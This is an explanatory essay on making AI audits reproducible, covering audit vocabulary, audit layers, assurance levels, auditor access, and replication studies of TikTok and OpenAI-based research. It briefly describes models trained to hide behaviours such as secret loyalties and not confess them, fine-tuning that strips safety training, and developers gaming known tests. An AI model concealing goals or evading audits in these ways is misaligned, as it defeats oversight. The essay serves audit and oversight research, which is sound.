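# Reproducible AI audits and the governance they need

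## What is an AI audit, and what would make one reproducible?

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, leading to a conclusion meant for others to rely on. The idea comes from older trades such as accounting and safety inspection. Accountants check a company's books for shareholders who can't see them, and safety inspectors check factories on behalf of the workers. AI auditors have examined hiring tools, face-analysis software and the recommender systems that choose what people see online. More recently, they have examined large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots.

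Roughly speaking, an audit is reproducible if somebody else could redo it and get the same result. But "the same result" might mean the same number or only the same verdict, and a verdict that was correct at the time of the audit may be wrong three months later.

### The parts of an audit

The standard vocabulary for audits comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) describe an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" in which auditors gather objective evidence and determine how far it meets the audit criteria. The European Union Agency for Railways publishes nearly the same definition and notes that auditors must not be responsible for what they audit.

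Suppose a bank wants to put a chatbot on its website and hires an auditor to find out whether it will help people commit fraud. The object of the audit is the chatbot as customers will use it. (In other audits it could be the underlying model or the developer's safety practices, and the auditor's access could range from typing in questions to inspecting the model's internals.) The criterion is that the chatbot may give usable help in at most 5% of cases. The evidence is a file of 200 fraudulent requests, with the chatbot's answers and a grade for each. Four answers (2%) gave usable help, so the auditor's finding is that the chatbot meets the criterion. The conclusion is the auditor's broader judgement, based on this and any other findings, that the chatbot is fit for launch. The audience is whoever acts on that judgement, here the bank's board and perhaps its regulator.

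People who commission audits often skip some of these parts. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) warn that if the parties don't agree beforehand on what the audit will examine, the results will disappoint somebody. They want the parties to settle what the audit should prove, its scope, its timing, who carries it out and who else takes part.

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It is a test, or a set of tests, of a model or system. In the bank's case, it is the 200 requests and their grades. An evaluation provides evidence for an audit, but somebody still has to choose the criterion and draw the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations operating them. The audits it describes include both evaluation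 and verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true.

A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare models. A benchmark score of 87 is neither a pass nor a fail until someone sets a threshold and gives a reason for it. Another kind of evaluation is the human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people at a task. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both kinds for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

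In a red-team exercise, people attack a system to find out how it fails. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attempts is little evidence that the system has none. Brundage and colleagues want to keep these loosely structured exercises alongside standardised audits because they reveal failures that a fixed procedure would miss.

Certification is a formal statement that something conforms to a standard. An audit can provide the basis for a certificate, but many audits don't lead to one.

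### Who does the auditing

ISO sorts audits by the auditor's relation to the auditee, the organisation being audited. In an internal audit, the organisation examines itself or pays someone else to do so. In a customer-commissioned audit, a buyer or another interested party examines a supplier. In a third-party audit, a body independent of both, such as a certifier or a government regulator, carries out the examination.

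Internal auditors usually have the easiest access. Ema and colleagues point out that they can start at the planning stage, whereas external auditors mostly arrive after development. But Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders don't regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations carry them out in different ways and rarely share the results. An outsider can't repeat an audit if the company doesn't share its methods and results.

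Verma and colleagues are more optimistic about external audits, which they say produce objective reports. That seems too generous as a general rule. Even a formally independent auditor can depend on the auditee for everything needed to do the audit. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers who give outside assessors access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

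### Three kinds of repetition

Computer scientists have settled names for different ways of repeating a result. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, gives short definitions that carry over to audits:

- **Repeatability:** the same team gets the same result again with the same setup.
- **Reproducibility:** a different team gets the same result with the original team's setup.
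- **Replicability:** a different team reaches the same finding with a setup of its own.

Older papers often use "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. ACM did too until 2020, when it swapped them to match other sciences (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020).

Passing a higher one of the three does not guarantee passing the lower ones, as the bank's chatbot shows. Suppose the regulator's laboratory reruns the auditor's 200 requests, and a consumer group writes 200 of its own.

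Repeatability can fail even when the other checks succeed. A week later, the auditor's grader goes through the saved answers again and this time counts 13 harmful ones, or 6.5%, because the grader is inconsistent about borderline cases. The regulator's more consistent grader applies the same written rules and counts four, or 2%, and the consumer group also finds 2%. The published finding was right, even though the auditor's grader can't reliably get the same result again.

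Reproducibility can fail even when the auditor gets four every time and the consumer group's results from the live website agree. The regulator might still get 14, or 7%, because the auditor's files left out the system prompt, the standing instructions that the bank gives the chatbot before a customer types anything. In that case, the regulator has unknowingly tested a less guarded product.

Replicability can fail even when the auditor and the regulator agree perfectly. The consumer group phrases its requests in slang, as real fraudsters might, and gets harmful help 22 times, or 11%. The auditor's figure was reliable for the 200 sentences it was based on, but the bank had assumed it described the chatbot in general.

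### The measurement, the judgement and the date

Those definitions come from research, where the result is usually a measurement. An audit also includes a judgement based on the measurement, and ISO's stated aim concerns that judgement: auditors working independently should reach similar conclusions in similar circumstances. Auditors can obtain the same measurement but judge it differently, or reach the same judgement from different measurements.

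In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) ran fairness audits that kept the model, records, decision threshold and audit code fixed and varied only how the computer executed the model. In one set of runs, they changed only the precision of the arithmetic. On each of two graphics processors, this altered about 40 of a small language model's 204,204 decisions about people. The audit measurements differed slightly as a result, but no verdict changed under the tests they had specified in advance.

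The opposite happened when they weighted the data to represent the wider population. One gap between groups moved from 0.04999 to 0.0501 on one setup and 0.0503 on another. This changed the verdict because the tolerance was 0.05, even though most people would consider these measurements the same.

A larger shift came from running a bigger model in a compressed number format that companies use to cut operating costs. The audit compared the shares of men and women whom the model classified as employed. The gap between them fell from 0.0567 to 0.0417, which changed the verdict from fail to pass. But the compressed version also selected 54% of people where the original selected 45%, and when Zhang and Chu held the number selected equal, it failed too. The pass therefore doesn't show that compression made the model fairer. They also stress that ordinary precision changes did not routinely reverse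 conclusions. Wherever a verdict changed at the fixed thresholds, the result was within sampling error of the limit. Their cases do show that an audit report naming only the model and the test leaves out how the model was run, which can decide the verdict.

Judgements can also fail when the numbers are unchanged. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) began as a study of whether language models describe the structure of a prompt consistently, and the team then audited its own write-up. Of seven claims and assumptions, one remained strongly supported. The team found every failure without collecting new data, but a second team that only reran the original code would have missed them. Because this is one team checking one study, it can't show how common such failures are.

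Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They propose that audit reports state a validity period and the conditions under which the conclusion holds. Even if an auditor measured correctly, judged sensibly, and kept records good enough for anyone to confirm both, the bank's customers could be talking to a chatbot that has the same name but now behaves differently.

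### Why the people relying on an audit need this

The regulator in the earlier example counted 14 harmful answers where the auditor had counted four. The auditor may have made a mistake, the regulator's test may have differed in some way that nobody wrote down, or the bank may have changed the chatbot between the two tests. The right response would be to discipline the auditor in the first case, repair the test files in the second, or order a fresh audit in the third. When the numbers are small, chance alone can also produce such a gap. Without good records and some way to reach the original system, the regulator can't tell which explanation is correct, and everyone involved can choose the one that suits them.

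Brundage and colleagues hope that businesses and government agencies buying frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, will share independent audits instead of each running their own tests. Sharing saves money only if a buyer's own check would confirm the shared result. They also expect audits to help companies show in court that they took reasonable care before any harm occurred. But a court may hear the case long after the system has changed. If nobody can reconstruct what the auditor tested, the court may be left with two expert witnesses whose numbers conflict.

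Investors routinely rely on financial audits without redoing them, and full public repetition is probably too much to ask of AI audits as well. It may be enough that somebody trustworthy could repeat the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body might check audit quality by having a separate auditor redo an audit with equivalent access. But they would let auditors withhold evaluation techniques unique to them, and if the decisive test is one of those, the second auditor can't repeat the part that matters most.

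### Who controls the means of repetition

Some of the obstacles to reproducing an AI audit are technical. Others arise because a second team depends on other people for access to the system, the first team's records, the test questions, and permission to use them.

Auditors can lose access to a model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* rechecked the fifteen models it names in August 2026 and found that ten could no longer be queried. A second team could not repeat an audit of those ten, however good its statistics.

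Audits can also be hard to reproduce because a team may have good reasons to withhold its records. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026), a study of a multi-stage language-model system, came with enough stored material for others to recompute its metrics, but deliberately left out the raw prompts and responses. Outsiders can therefore check the analysis but can't replay the exchanges behind it. The paper also cautions that the same model identifier may give different outputs later.

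Repeating an audit requires sharing its test questions, but keeping them secret prevents developers from training a model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's questions without consent. In biosecurity, the questions and answer keys may themselves contain dangerous information.

Lastly, permission to repeat an audit depends on contracts. Brundage and colleagues write that third-party assessments of AI are mostly done under individually negotiated, strictly confidential agreements, sometimes without disclosing who the assessors were. A second team would find it hard to ask to repeat an assessment without knowing who did it or on what terms.

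### What policymakers lose

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) argue in *Reproducibility* that weak reproducibility damages policy well before any particular rule is written. They discuss AI research in general and use "reproducibility" in its older sense, meaning that a different team obtains the same result with a different setup.

The argument centers on the "signal-to-noise ratio", the number of papers with genuine, reproducible insights compared with the number whose findings don't hold up. Policymakers fail to demand better standards, so the ratio falls. Governance specialists then struggle to see what AI can do and which risks deserve priority, and they pass poor information to the people who propose policy. Companies that know more than their regulators can exploit the confusion. The result may be regulatory capture, where rules serve the industry they were meant to restrain.

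Much of the evidence Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite comes from other sciences. When researchers tried to repeat 100 psychology studies, only 36% gave a significant result in the original direction. A cancer-biology project planned to repeat 193 experiments but completed only 50, with effects 85% smaller on average. Their main policy example is a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, which linked high public debt to slow growth and which governments cited to justify austerity. Later analysts found missing data and calculation errors, and their corrected figures showed no common pattern across countries. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams fear that the problem will be worse in AI because of the field's pace. Yearly publications in information and computer science grew 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 34% in economics, the next fastest-growing field they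 list.

Unreliable findings do reach policymakers, who are badly placed to filter them, but the causal argument is weaker. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams repeat the suggestion that the Reinhart and Rogoff paper supported a eurozone treaty limiting debt to 60% of GDP, but that limit goes back to the Maastricht Treaty of 1992. Their direct measure for AI is a count of conference papers that mention the code-sharing site GitHub, which they call a weak gauge. Their argument that this leads to regulatory capture rests on economic theory about firms that know more than their regulators, not on a documented AI case.

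Still, the worry about capture seems to apply more to audits than to research. If a paper on a public model is bad, other researchers could test the model themselves and challenge it. With a closed system, the audited company may control the only deep access, so a regulator who can't repeat the audit has only the company's account and whatever can be learned from outside. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend larger samples, publication of negative results, and preregistration, which means registering predictions and tests before seeing any data. Brundage and colleagues also recommend preregistration for auditors, and larger samples are often a question of budget. Publishing negative results is harder, because an auditor who finds that a safeguard doesn't work may have signed a contract that gives the developer a say in whether the finding is published.

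## What should be audited, and how much access does the auditor need?

The auditor in the bank example examined a single chatbot. But a bank would probably build its chatbot on another company's general-purpose model, and that company chose the training data, tested the model and decided when to sell it. If the chatbot helps a fraudster, the fault could lie in the bank's instructions, the model or the developer's safety practices. An auditor who can only type questions into the bank's website will see the harmful answer but may not be able to tell which of these caused it.

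### Three layers of audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of audit: governance audits of the company that develops a model, model audits before release, and application audits of the products built on the model. A developer can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, and a firm that builds a product on it can't fix the training data, so auditing only one of them isn't enough. The paper recommends outside auditors at each layer, though not necessarily the same ones, because reviewing a company's procedures and testing a model take different skills.

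Suppose a software firm sells employers an assistant that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model that the firm licenses from a large developer.

**The governance audit** examines whether the developer's organisational procedures would catch the risks particular to language models. Mökander and colleagues want the auditors to review those procedures, compile a record of how the company developed the model, and map who is responsible for what. The auditors' evidence comes from documents, staff, facilities and the training data, so they need about as much access as the developer's own employees have. The full report goes to the developer's management and board. Regulators and downstream firms may get selected parts, such as the model's intended and forbidden uses. In the hiring case, the auditors might learn that the developer forbids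 rejecting applicants without human review, but that nobody there has the job of reading complaints from firms that use the model.

**The model audit** takes place after the model's initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product. The auditors examine what the model can do and where it fails. Since they can't test every future use, Mökander and colleagues suggest concentrating on properties that carry over to many products and that existing tools can measure. Their examples are performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness, and how hard it is to extract training data from the model. Auditors can test truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 areas, although a good score doesn't imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised field. The auditors also review the training data, and they need enough access to inspect and alter the model itself.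 Their report on the model's limitations can help the developer retrain it and downstream firms design their products. Here they might report that the model summarises applications less accurately when the applicant has taken a long career break.

**The application audit** examines the finished product and has two parts. In the functionality part, auditors check that the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and that it fits the uses the developer intended. In the impact part, they examine how the product affects people and the environment, regardless of its purpose, before launch and through monitoring afterwards. Auditors usually need only to query the product and read public documents. For the hiring assistant, they would check whether employers keep a human reviewer, as the developer requires, and compare its recommendations for men and women. They might find that it recommends too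 few women because more women than men in the applicant pool have taken career breaks. Mökander and colleagues want at least a summary of such results to be public.

The audit at each layer is supposed to inform the others. The application auditors knew to look at human review because of the governance audit, and at career breaks because of the model audit. Their logs go back to the developer, which can retrain the model and correct its documentation. At the next governance audit, the auditors check whether the developer has a way to act on those logs. In this example it didn't, so the warning about women applicants would have gone to an unmonitored inbox.

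### What the layers can miss

Mökander and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A score for "truthfulness" may not measure truthfulness, and they leave open who should carry out the audits. Some harms, such as job losses from automation, need political remedies, which auditors cannot supply. They also expect problems if many more organisations become able to train models, or if every user gets a personalised one, because there would be too many developers and versions to audit this way.

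The proposal is also based on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews, not on a trial with a real model. The nearest thing to field evidence is *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023), a doctoral thesis. Mökander spent 12 months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and underwent an external audit. He concludes that well-designed audits help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks, but that they have significant conceptual, technical and institutional limits. AstraZeneca funded the doctorate, and one company's audit can't show whether the three layers would work together on a language model.

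Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, argue that auditors who concentrate on models will miss failures that arise when components interact with each other, with their surroundings or with other systems. They screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on AI audits that treat the integration of a system as central. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing changed the control software without adequate review and without training pilots to handle the resulting errors. In the hiring assistant, a file converter might scramble two-column CVs before the model reads them, so a model that passed every test could still recommend the wrong people.

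This isn't aimed at the three layers in particular, and an application audit should in principle cover the assembled product. But Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits obligatory and use application audits more selectively. They would also give auditors the least access at the application layer, where the components meet. The remedy isn't ready either, since 65.5% of the documents Davis and colleagues reviewed propose or conceptualise an approach instead of applying an existing one.

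### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues go further and make the organisation the main unit of audit, at least for companies that develop frontier AI. Their worry is that auditors can be right about the thing they examined and wrong about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one:

- The auditors examine the flagship product, while the company uses a riskier model internally.
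- The company changes the configuration after the test, for instance by relaxing a filter or adding a tool.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them once it is part of an agent that carries out long chains of actions.
- The public service is secure, but the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) are easy to steal. A thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

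To avoid these errors, they want auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. They include hardware partly because unexplained computer use may point to a training run the company hasn't disclosed.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, failures of information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Their framework excludes wider changes to society, such as people gradually losing skills. They compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't do very significant harm. This comparison is useful, but it only tests the categories against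 harms that people have already noticed and reported.

The firm selling the hiring assistant would fall outside this scheme because it neither trains models nor significantly extends their capabilities. Brundage and colleagues consider an audit of such a firm fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying system. The two proposals therefore complement each other fairly well, since the application audit covers the products that Brundage and colleagues leave out.

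### Four levels of assurance

No auditor can check everything, and readers of an audit need to know what the auditors took on trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means more confidence in the audit's conclusion, whether or not it favors the company, so an AAL-3 audit could firmly establish that a company's safeguards are bad.

| Level | Typical access | What the auditors take on trust | Feasibility and cost, as estimated in January 2026 |
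|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents and interviews; usually a few weeks | Most of what the company tells them | Possible already; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; safety documents, samples of logs and interviews across departments; months | That their samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
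| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision; several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027, with large investments; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several teams; continuous | That nobody has an unknown way around the checks; they don't assume the company is honest | Possibly late 2027, with large investments; several million dollars a year |

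After an AAL-1 audit, the auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. But they could have missed abilities that take more skill to bring out, and they would have no way to discover a second model that the company had concealed. Brundage and colleagues count the nonprofit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

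Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and they suggest it could be used, for example, to check a safety agreement between the United States and China. The dates for the top two levels look optimistic. AAL-3 would require cryptographic records of training and a comprehensive study of the models' inner workings, and they called AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote.

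### Why queries may not be enough

The levels assume that auditors learn more when they see more. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the fullest argument for this. They distinguish four kinds of access:

- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
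- **White-box:** the auditor has the whole model, including its weights and its activations (the internal signals it produces while processing an input), and can train it further.
- **Outside-the-box:** the auditor sees the material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

(Mökander and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, for access that also includes documents and staff.)

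Casper and colleagues object to black-box audits mainly because there are far too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out without further assumptions. The auditor also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

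White-box access lets auditors search for failures more efficiently, because they can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output instead of guessing. This works better for images than for text, since words don't change by small amounts, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive. White-box access also lets auditors train the model a little further. Other researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a model's safety training, which exposes abilities that its refusals had hidden.

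The remaining benefit is that the auditor can study how the model represents information. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor limited to queries can only look for signs of pandering in the model's answers, but one who can see the activations can train a simple classifier to detect whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues say that if the classifier can't find that information anywhere in the model, there is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to it. However, the classifier might fail because it is a poor classifier, and they acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

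Documents help with a different problem, finding out why a system behaves as it does and whether anyone should have known about it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) gives the example of Facebook's News Feed. Around 2017, one of its formulas for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider might not have discovered the weighting by querying the feed, but an auditor with the training documents could have seen it and asked someone to justify it.

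At AAL-2, Brundage and colleagues have auditors interview staff across the company to learn how they make decisions in practice, which may differ from the written policy. In the hiring case, queries could show that the assistant disadvantages women, and the model's internals might show that it treats career breaks as a sign of low ability. Only documents and staff could show that the developer had known about the problem for a year.

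Auditors need time as well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats time as a separate part of access, alongside the model and information about it. The paper notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, an evaluator may be unable to design tests for that model or find out whether a strange result is a bug.

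### The case for starting with queries

Cen and Alur defend black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. The same training data or training procedure can produce many different models, so auditors who see only the data and procedure can't tell how the final system behaves. Query results are evidence about the system itself. Black-box access also lets auditors use one standard test on many systems and keep using it after a developer redesigns the model, and it requires the developer to reveal very little.

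Cen and Alur's position is closer to Casper and colleagues' than the two papers' titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal a developer's intentions and that some audits need more than black-box access. They and Casper and colleagues disagree mostly about what the default should be. Cen and Alur think that access to the entire development process is often unnecessary, while Casper and colleagues fear that black-box audits will become the norm and give the public false reassurance. Cen and Alur overstate their case when they say that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The regulator in the bank example had black-box access, but to a chatbot without its system prompt.

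In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of access experimentally. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to confess to it. An automated investigator running on a small Anthropic model then tried to identify each version's hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

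The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, a black-box one that used a second model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. No white-box tool did as well. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but one meant to steer the target towards honesty lowered the overall rate to 22.3%.

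So giving an auditor more access doesn't guarantee that the auditor will find more.

White-box access may still be useful, because the experiment tested tools for reading and steering the model's internal signals but not further training or the more efficient attacks that Casper and colleagues describe. The investigator also often failed to use good evidence that a tool supplied, and a more capable auditor might make better use of it. Even the best "black-box" auditor had more access than the public, because the winning tool bypasses the usual chat format, which a customer on a bank's website can't do.

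### Security and trade secrets

Developers' main objection to deeper access is that auditors might leak something, a concern Charnock and colleagues take seriously. Even with grey-box access, an evaluator may be able to infer details of a model's size and design from its output probabilities. An evaluator with a version that lacks safeguards could misuse it, and one who works for several developers could unintentionally pass know-how between them. Protecting against these risks also takes staff time that the developer may not have to spare.

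Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. Auditors could run white-box tests remotely while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or write their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Contracts could set penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that the developer's employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

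These replies are most convincing for documents and on-site work, where other industries have long experience. Remote access to a model's internals is harder. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some combinations of internal signals might let an auditor reconstruct the weights, and that nobody has yet designed an interface that is flexible, comprehensive and secure enough. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests, but only on small models that are not in commercial use.

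### Who can repeat a deep audit

Anyone with an account can repeat a black-box audit of a public product if the auditors publish their questions and the product hasn't changed. Auditors can also specify this kind of access precisely. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), GPT-6 Astra audited medical models, some of which contained flaws the researchers had planted. In the main condition, it could only run calculations and query the model, with 60 seconds for each call and no access to weights, files or the network. Another team with the same models could set up the same conditions from that description.

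Deeper access can make a measurement more precise. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who see the model's probabilities can get less variable results than those who only sample its answers. But a second team then needs the same access and the same model to replicate the test. Charnock and colleagues want developers to keep a model available to evaluators after newer versions replace it, because independent teams can't otherwise replicate the tests. Even then, a later team couldn't repeat every part of an AAL-3 audit, in which auditors review major decisions as the company makes them.

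Openly released models partly avoid this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues published their models, investigator and evaluation code, so any team with enough computing power can repeat their white-box tests. For closed models, the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose would receive the unredacted reports at AAL-3 and could inspect the audit itself. At AAL-4, several independently selected teams would verify the company's claims without depending on one another. The public would get the best-supported conclusions available, but would have to trust the people given access. Auditors could add some black-box tests for anyone to rerun, although a successful rerun wouldn't confirm the confidential findings.

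## How often do audit findings hold up when another team repeats them?

Repeating an audit can take a lot of work, even when it needs only public access. For *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent roughly nine person-months over five months repeating earlier audits of TikTok's video recommendation system. Several of the main findings had changed.

Too few teams have repeated AI audits for anyone to say how often the findings fail to hold up. The examples are the TikTok work, an attempt to repeat software-engineering experiments that used OpenAI's models, and three exercises in which government institutes tested the same models together.

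### TikTok, three years later

Mosnar and colleagues mainly followed a 2022 audit by Boeker and Urman and a 2024 one by Vombatkere and colleagues. Both earlier teams used bots, automated accounts that pose as users, to find out which actions most influence what TikTok recommends. Mosnar and colleagues ran their bots in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman ran theirs.

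Mosnar and colleagues ran 17 scenarios with pairs of bots on TikTok's website. Both bots in a pair had new accounts, logged in at the same time and scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart. In one scenario the two bots were identical, to measure the usual noise between feeds. In the others, one bot was the control and the other did one thing differently, such as liking videos about pets or food, following a few creators, watching some videos for longer, or appearing to be in another country. If the two feeds differed by more than the usual noise, that one change was the likely cause.

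The earlier teams found that following a creator influenced the feed most, and that watching a video for longer mattered about as much as liking it. In 2025, watching had the most influence and following came second, while liking only worked if the bot stuck to particular topics. The earlier teams also found little gain from watching more than 75% of a video, but the new bots got a strong effect by playing videos for four times their length. Feeds also varied more between two bots that behaved identically, with their similarity, judged by the videos' hashtags, falling from 35% to 10% on average.

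One earlier result roughly held up. Vombatkere and colleagues had found that 30–50% of recommended videos reflected a user's interests, and the repeat audit found about 36% for bots interested in particular topics.

Mosnar and colleagues also repeated four of the scenarios with fresh accounts and found no significant differences. The findings seem to have been stable over weeks but not over years, although repeating four scenarios once is a fairly weak test.

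The choice of metric mattered at least as much as the passage of time. One way to detect personalisation is to check whether a feed moves from popular to niche videos. By this measure, liking and following at random appeared to have a strong effect: the average popularity of videos fell by 67% for those bots and by 18% for their controls. Watching random videos for longer appeared to have the opposite effect, with a fall of 2% against nearly 38% for the controls. Longer watching ranked first only when Mosnar and colleagues compared hashtags instead. Even then, it made the b
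ots' and controls' feeds just one or two percentage points less similar, which seems a small difference to base a ranking on.

The effect of location also depended on the metric, so an auditor could honestly report either a huge effect or a moderate one. On a strict measure of hashtag overlap, the American feeds were about ten times more similar to each other than to the feeds of most bots abroad. On a lenient measure, which counted two videos as similar if they shared a single hashtag or part of one, the American feeds were 80–90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to most of the foreign ones.

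### Whose fault was it?

Mosnar and colleagues divide the obstacles they met into those caused by the earlier audits and those caused by the platform.

The audits' own faults were mostly in their documentation. Boeker and Urman had published their code, but parts of it were missing, and Mosnar and colleagues had to work out the structure of the database themselves. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code was broken. The papers left out details such as how long a bot should watch each video, and in places they did not match the code. The audits also had design errors. In some of the earlier setups, bots spent less time on the videos they were meant to be interested in than on other videos, which would have signalled to TikTok the opposite of what the auditors intended.

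TikTok had changed as well. Boeker and Urman's bots had followed a sports event that was long over. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. The code of TikTok's web pages changed several times during the new study, so Mosnar and colleagues had to keep repairing their bots. TikTok banned five bots towards the end of their runs and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up running them there.

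Mosnar and colleagues think that the platform's changes may do more damage than the auditors' mistakes, which good research practice could easily prevent. But they can't say how much each contributed here. The watch-time result might differ because TikTok changed its recommender or because the original design was faulty. Without a list of the videos that the original bots saw, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from a new algorithm or new content.

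The new audit may have gone wrong too. Mosnar and colleagues used European privacy law to request the data TikTok held on their bots. The watch histories matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for non-bot accounts that used only the website, so TikTok may have been ignoring those actions there. If so, the finding that watching matters most is partly about the website, and an audit through the phone app might rank the actions differently.

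### Experiments on OpenAI's models

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat academic studies, not audits. The studies had no auditee, and no board or regulator was waiting for the results, but the researchers worked much as an auditor with black-box access does.

Angermeir and colleagues started with 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete. The team managed to run five of the 18 studies. They fully reproduced none, partly reproduced two and failed to reproduce three. If anything, the sample favoured reproducible work, because they had picked seven of the 85 papers for having a badge from ACM, the computing society, for their research materials.

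They ran each of the five experiments up to 30 times, within a budget of $500, and checked whether the published figures fell inside the range that covered 95% of their own results.

- **Translating code between programming languages:** the original success rate from Python was 79.9%. In 15 reruns it never exceeded 56%.
- **A new way of prompting models to summarise code:** the method still slightly beat the standard one for Java, but did worse than it for Python and PHP.
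- **Writing text-search patterns:** only five of 26 figures held up, although the trends were similar.
- **Finding security flaws in code:** about two-thirds of the figures held up.
- **Interpreting computer logs:** 25 of 32 figures held up, and the rest were close.

The prompting study is the most worrying for anyone who relies on this kind of work, because a practical recommendation was reversed. A firm that adopted the method for its Python code would now get worse summaries.

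The two partial successes aren't necessarily the most dependable studies, because this kind of check is easier to pass when the experiment is noisy. In the security study, one measure of accuracy ranged from 50% to 82% over the 30 runs, so almost any plausible published figure would have passed. In the log study, the reruns were so consistent that a published score of 0.881 failed because it was below the lowest new score, 0.897.

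Most papers failed before anyone could compare results. Of the 85, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to reconstruct the study. Eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Among the 18 that looked promising, the usual problems were missing scripts and unspecified versions of supporting software. The only cause specific to commercial AI was that OpenAI had retired a model the study used, which happened in at least four cases.

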